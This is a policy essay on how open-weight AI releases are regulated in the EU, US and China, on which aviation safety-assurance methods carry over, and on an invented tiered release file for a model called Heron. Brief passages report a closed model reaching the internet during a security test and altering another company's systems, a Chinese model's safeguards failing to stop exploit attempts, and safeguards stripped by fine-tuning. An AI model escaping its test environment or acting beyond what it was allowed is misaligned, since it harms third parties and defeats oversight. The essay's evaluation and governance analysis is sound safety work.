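The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, partially exempts open-source developers from its rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, a developer qualifies if it uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. A qualifying developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

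The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of those models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, to reduce the risks they find, and to report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights under an open licence.

The Act does not require an outsider to carry out the evaluation. Companies can, however, sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model in addition to testing it themselves, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company searches early but cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta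 did in 2025, can show their compliance in another way.

European officials are still working out who should count as a qualified, independent reviewer. Concordia AI was one of 20 organisations that the European AI Office chose for a workshop on this question in 2026. The answer will matter for open-weight developers. A rule against developers paying their reviewers, for example, would have excluded the V4 Pro assessment.

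### What American law and government programmes require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers open-weight models because it treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could comply by disclosing that there was none. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller open-weight developers are exempt from them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

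The federal government introduced a voluntary safety review for frontier models in August 2026. Officials have disclosed little about it, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a technology trade group against restrictions on open models. In *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review*, Park (2026) gives more detail, including 30 days of early access for CAISI. These terms need confirmation from a more reliable source, because the site that published the article seems to use AI-generated reporters.

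MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but argues that the review should include them. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new model from the same testing.

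Critics reply that such a review would be pointless because people can remove the safeguards the government has just approved. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, but this argument is only partly convincing because a closed model's developer can still respond. A stronger answer is that the government could test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

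Despite the reported exclusion, the government has tested open-weight models separately. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that a joint US and British analysis found recent Chinese models well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks. The analysis also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits. Tests like these inform the public, but they do not give the government a say in whether a developer publishes the weights.

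According to Anthropic, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House said on December 3 that six of them had agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

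The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The list leaves out the main Chinese developers, as well as Thinking Machines and Amazon, which had published the weights of Ergo two days before the announcement. The commitment applies to the company rather than to each release, so a signatory could hire an auditor who never examines an open-weight model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and finds this plausible, even though the pilot is narrower than Altman had promised.

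### What China requires

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster concludes that officials did not consider those releases unacceptably risky and have not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for stronger measures against loss of control.

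Beijing also has strategic reasons to favour open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Chinese government departments and the military can run open-weight models offline on classified data. Chinese chip makers can also adapt their products to these models. China would lose these benefits if a rule stopped all open releases.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that vary by model. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would need a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive technology would generally stay closed. Huang Li would forbid publishing any weights that people could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons or to find vulnerabilities in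 computer systems. Applied strictly, her rule would probably prohibit publishing the weights of most capable coding models, since finding vulnerabilities is also ordinary defensive work.

Unlike the EU's rules and the American programme, Chen's middle tier would require an outside review before publication. But Cheung and Wang found in August that such proposals had not yet become law. By then, the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

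Officials may also think they can wait. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next open release. Waiting was less risky when Chinese models were about six months behind. If the lag were 64 days, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, officials would have about two months to notice the danger, understand it and act before the weights came out.

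## Which safety-critical requirements can be applied to open-weight models?

Most rules about how a company organises its checking can be applied to open-weight models, including assurance levels based on possible harm, independent review and careful records. Rules that depend on a detailed specification cannot be applied, because nobody specifies what each weight should do. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty with machine learning, and for now they accept machine learning only for narrow tasks in which a mistake could not cause a catastrophe.

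### Requirement by requirement

| Requirement | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Levels based on the worst harm | Yes, with changes | The developer must include misuse and count the harm from all copies over their lifetime |
| Independent review | Yes | Reviewers need the weights, permission to retrain them and enough time before publication |
| Fixed, identified versions | Yes | The published file never changes |
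| Problem reports | Partly | Users can report faults, but the developer can only warn people and correct its next model |
| Retesting after changes | Until publication | Strangers who alter the model have no duty to test it |
| Safety case | Yes, with fewer arguments | The developer cannot rely on safeguards that people can remove |
| Tool qualification | It becomes validation of evaluations | A faulty test or grader can make a dangerous model look safe |
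| Tests based on requirements | Only for a few harms | The developer can specify what a model must not enable, but not everything it should do |
| Tracing from requirements to code | No | The weights do not implement written requirements |
| Structural coverage | No | Almost any input runs nearly all of the code |
| Operating limits | On paper | Users can ignore them |
| Backup systems and switches | No | Each user decides whether to have them |

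Assurance levels based on potential harm can be applied to open-weight models, but a developer has to do some testing before assigning a level. An aircraft engineer knows from the design that the entertainment system cannot move the rudder, whereas nobody can tell from a model's design whether it could help someone make a pathogen. A standard could therefore put every model in the strictest level until a short screening test shows that it belongs in a lower one. The developer would run this test on a copy of the model trained to comply with harmful requests.

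Keeping track of versions is easier for open weights than for most software. The developer can publish a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters a single weight. A hospital can then confirm that it has exactly the version the testers examined. If the fingerprints don't match, the developer's evidence is about a different file, although the fingerprint can't stop anyone from using the altered copy.

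Aviation's rules on changes apply less fully to open-weight models. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains how they work for a qualified software tool. If nothing has changed, the developer can keep using the tool. If only its operating environment has changed, the developer has to show that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the developer works out which parts of the qualification to repeat. A model developer could treat a new search tool as a change to the environment and further training as a change to the model, but after publication other people make these changes.

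Tool qualification is a useful requirement for open-weight models. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, would apply the usual rule to AI tools, under which a tool needs qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without checking it independently. By that rule, a model developer should qualify its evaluations. For example, if an automated grader marks the answers, experts should mark a sample by hand and count what the grader missed. The developer should also run each test on a model already known to have the dangerous capability, because a test on which every model scores zero may be broken.

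### Why tracing and coverage fail

In the ground spoiler program described earlier, a reviewer can point to the line that compares the wheel speed with 50 knots and to the requirement behind it. Suppose engineers trained a neural network on records of 100,000 landings instead. It might make the right decision almost every time, but no single weight would contain the 50-knot rule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft aviation standard for machine learning, describes the same gap, in which the machine develops the detailed design and engineers cannot trace it directly to the functions the system needs.

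Structural coverage fails because the program that runs a network performs nearly the same operations, mostly multiplication and addition, for every input. A single landing could run almost every line. Engineers would therefore learn very little from full coverage, since the network's decisions depend on the values of the weights. They can still trace and cover the conventional software around the network.

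One partial substitute is to trace the model back to its training data, which Zietsman describes as part of the draft standard's approach. An open-weight developer could record which documents it removed before training, so that a reviewer could check a claim that the model was not trained on a certain kind of biology. But the reviewer could not tell from this record why the model gives a particular answer.

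Zietsman also blames randomness, because a language model often chooses its next word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This seems a smaller problem. Pai points out that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Testers who have the weights can turn off random word choice and get largely repeatable answers, but they would still have no specification to compare those answers with.

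### How aviation treats machine learning

EASA set out its approach, called learning assurance, in a 2024 concept paper. Learning assurance is planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the finished component meets its requirements, including on data it has not seen before. The developer must first define the component's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it has to work. For a camera system, this might include the weather, the time of day and the types of airport. The domain determines which training and test data the developer needs.

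The agency also limits how critical a learned component can be.

| Kind of learning | Strictest software level accepted at first |
|---|---|
| Supervised, from labelled examples | C |
| Unsupervised, from unlabelled data | D |
| Reinforcement, by trial and error | Outside the 2024 guidance |

EASA excludes levels A and B because there is little operating experience and no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows. Until then, developers may not assign a learned component a lower level than its function would normally require. If doubts remain about a component, the developer may have to add a monitor that hands control to a conventional backup, or let the crew switch the function off. The developer must also keep collecting safety data in service. A publisher of open weights could not promise any of these protections.

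Research results are consistent with these limits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that learned systems have proved compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in a few uses, such as classifying runway signs. Standard methods are insufficient above that level.

It would be too simple for a regulator to copy these limits for open weights, which would mean forbidding any release that could contribute to mass deaths, the equivalent of level A. A cockpit component has to work nearly every time, whereas the publisher of a model has to show that people cannot use it for certain purposes. A model too weak to be useful in a cockpit might therefore be safe to publish.

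The aviation rules were still unfinished in late 2026. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate without anyone present.

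The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has taken longer. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, created a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The first issue will cover only supervised-learning models that stop learning before use, and only at levels C and below. It leaves out information security, where much of the risk from open weights lies. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot. In August 2025 the two organisations were aiming to publish in June 2026, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still listed as a draft on October 2. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a new target of December 31, 2026, with supporting guidance and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

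### The missing specification

All of this guidance assumes that somebody can state what the system is for. The no-entry sign detector that Pai describes shows how precise such a statement can be. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system may have to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the detector examines 12 images. From these figures and the safety target, engineers can work out how often the detector may miss a sign in a single image, then test the detector on pictures of airports.

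Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for AI risk were written for narrow systems and begin with the intended use. Nobody can specify a single intended use for a general-purpose model, which people might use to write a poem, prepare a tax return or create a computer virus. One response, from the US standards agency NIST, is to write separate profiles for sectors such as finance and health care. But developers also have to consider misuse, and methods for anticipating it remain immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on the prompts and tools people give it.

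A profile works well for an organisation that uses an open-weight model for one job. For example, a hospital that wants summaries of discharge letters can specify their length and language, collect a representative sample, and set a limit on serious omissions. Aviation's methods therefore suit some users of open weights better than they suit the publisher.

The publisher can specify a few things the model must not enable. One requirement might be that a team with $5 million and six months cannot turn the model into a reliable guide for a novice who wants to grow a dangerous virus. Testers can check a requirement this specific by looking for a counterexample, although failing to find one would not prove the model safe.

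Zietsman, who promotes his own system for scoring the instructions that govern AI systems, would apply aviation's requirements to those instructions rather than to the model. A company's standing instructions can be complete and consistent even if the model's behavior is not. This approach offers little protection for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can delete the instructions. It works better for the developer's own file of release evidence, which could state which claim each test supports and which changes would make the evidence out of date.

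### Proposals for tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they have demonstrated its safety. Most models could remain fully open. A frontier model that exceeded the safety thresholds but had clear scientific benefits would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that withholds the weights. Some future models might never be safe enough for any of these levels of access.

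The proposal is a sensible outline, but it does not set the thresholds that would make it a standard. It leaves most of them to government AI safety institutes and specialists, who may disagree. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that making such weapons still required substantial expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND examined general language models and was much more alarmed. Committees drawn from these two groups could set very different thresholds.

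The comparison with UK Biobank also has a weakness. A researcher who leaks medical records mainly harms the people in them, but one who leaks a dangerous model's weights makes the model available to everyone the restriction was meant to exclude.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a stricter system in which a regulator could eventually decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. The regulator would rely on independent tests and could require more tests or safeguards before deciding. Belfield would use the computing power spent on training to select models for scrutiny, because governments often learn what a model can do only after it is trained. But the developer can test the finished model before release, so the test results should determine its tier, though computing power is a reasonable way to decide who must run the tests.

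DeepSeek's tiers depend on test results, but they shift when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Levels tied to harm, as in aviation, would not change with competitors' releases. The scheme below is an illustration.

| Release level | Worst realistic use of an altered copy | Evidence needed before publication |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mass casualties | Full tampering tests, outside reviewers who have the weights, and approval from outside the company |
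| B | Some deaths, or serious damage to essential services | Full tampering tests and outside reviewers who have the weights |
| C | Fraud or other serious harm to many individuals | Tests on a copy trained to comply, checked by a separate department |
| D | Little harm | The screening test |

### A release file for an invented model

Suppose a company wants to publish Heron, a general-purpose model that is particularly good at coding. Its file might look like this.

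| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Version | One set of weights, identified by its fingerprint |
| Level | A, because the screening test could not rule out useful help with a pathogen |
| Attackers | A team with $5 million and six months, and a novice who uses the team's altered copy |
| Findings that would stop release | Any altered copy scores above 50 on the biology test, or takes over a simulated company network without human help |
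| Tests run | 12 altered copies made by the company and four by the reviewer, all tested with web search |
| Reviewer and access | An outside laboratory, paid from an industry fund, with the weights, the training records and eight weeks |
| Results | A top biology score of 46 after correction, and no networks taken over |
| Argument | Even the best altered copies fall well short of enabling serious harm |
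| Residual doubts | Future techniques, missing hazards, and how well the tests represent real attacks |
| Decision | Publish after 60 days of hosted use, with an outside board's approval |

The company gives the reviewer the two stopping conditions before anyone runs a test. Specialists have judged that a copy scoring 60 in biology would give a novice serious help. The company's last two models gained six and eight points from new techniques in the two years after their release, so it subtracts a 10-point margin and sets the limit at 50.

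The company's best copy scores 41, but one of the reviewer's copies scores 44. The file uses the higher score because an attacker needs only one good method. A hand-marked sample then shows that the automated grader rejects 4% of correct answers, so the score is corrected to about 46 by dividing 44 by 0.96.

The reviewer also objects that the hacking test is too small. The company's copies failed on all ten simulated networks, but that result is consistent with a success rate of up to 26% on similar networks. The company tests 90 more networks and the copies fail on those too, which lowers the upper bound to about 3%, though only for what these testers could do with these copies.

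The outside board approves publication because both results are within the limits. It records that two years of past improvements are a poor basis for predicting the next ten, and that nobody has shown how closely the biology test matches real laboratory work. The company then publishes the file without the details that would help an attacker.

Suppose that, a week before the planned release, someone publishes a fine-tuning method that adds seven points to the scores of similar models. The file lists new techniques among the changes that reopen the decision, so the reviewer tries the method on Heron and gets a score of 53. The company therefore does not publish the weights, even though they have not changed. It can keep Heron as a hosted service and publish a less capable version.

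If the method had appeared a week after publication, the company could only have warned people. The margin would still have been useful, since 53 is below 60, but much of it would have been used up in the first week.

All these numbers are invented, and real specialists would probably disagree about the 60, but it is better for them to disagree before they see the results.

### Objections to a formal standard

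The most obvious objection is cost. If a file like Heron's cost $3 million, it would add 3% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, and 600% to the cost of one that took $500,000. Belfield argues that thresholds based on computing power avoid most of this burden, because only a few companies train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Such thresholds work less well for fine-tuning, which can make someone else's powerful model more dangerous with very little computing power. A screening test would spare most small developers and still catch these cases. If a small company's model fails the screening, its size is not a good reason to exempt it, though a public fund could pay for the review.

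Rules in one country also cannot stop people from downloading weights published in another. Belfield proposes an international agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and the threat of losing imports is weaker against a country that makes its own chips, as China does. A less ambitious approach would be for governments to agree on what evidence to request from developers. EASA offers Asia-Pacific authorities common questions and terminology to use with applicants, without asking them to copy its rules. If several governments accepted the same kind of release file, a developer could prepare one for all of them.

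Some developers would still be outside the system. Strict rules could then drive customers from the companies that follow them to companies that don't, whose models have fewer checks. This is a strong reason to keep the most expensive requirements for the highest levels, but a weaker reason to have no requirements at all, because each dangerous model that a company withholds still gives defenders more time.

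ARP6983/ED-324 is good evidence that standards develop more slowly than the technology. The committee has worked on it for seven years, but the draft does not cover reinforcement learning, which is now a routine part of training language models. Özcan and colleagues also consider formal certification through ISO, the international standards body, too slow, and want safety institutes to develop thresholds and test methods in the meantime. A standard could separate the parts that age quickly from the rest. A list of biology tests may be obsolete within a year, but the rule that a developer must name a stopping condition before testing should last much longer. Aviation also has a precedent for temporary guidance, since EASA lets companies use its concept papers while it writes the formal rules.

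The last objection is that developers would produce paperwork without making anything safer, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. Zietsman explains that sufficient evidence in aviation has to support the particular claim, agree with the other records, and survive review by someone who did not produce it. "We tested the model for biological risks" would not meet that standard, but a statement that the best of 16 altered copies scored 46 against a limit of 50 might, because a reviewer could repeat the test to check the score.

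Even so, a developer could choose easy tests or set generous limits. Regulators should therefore track how often the files stop or delay a release. If a hundred files in a row ended in publication, developers might be withholding doubtful models before the process begins, or the limits might be too loose. Reviewers could check the limits by applying the same tests to a few models that specialists already consider too dangerous to publish.
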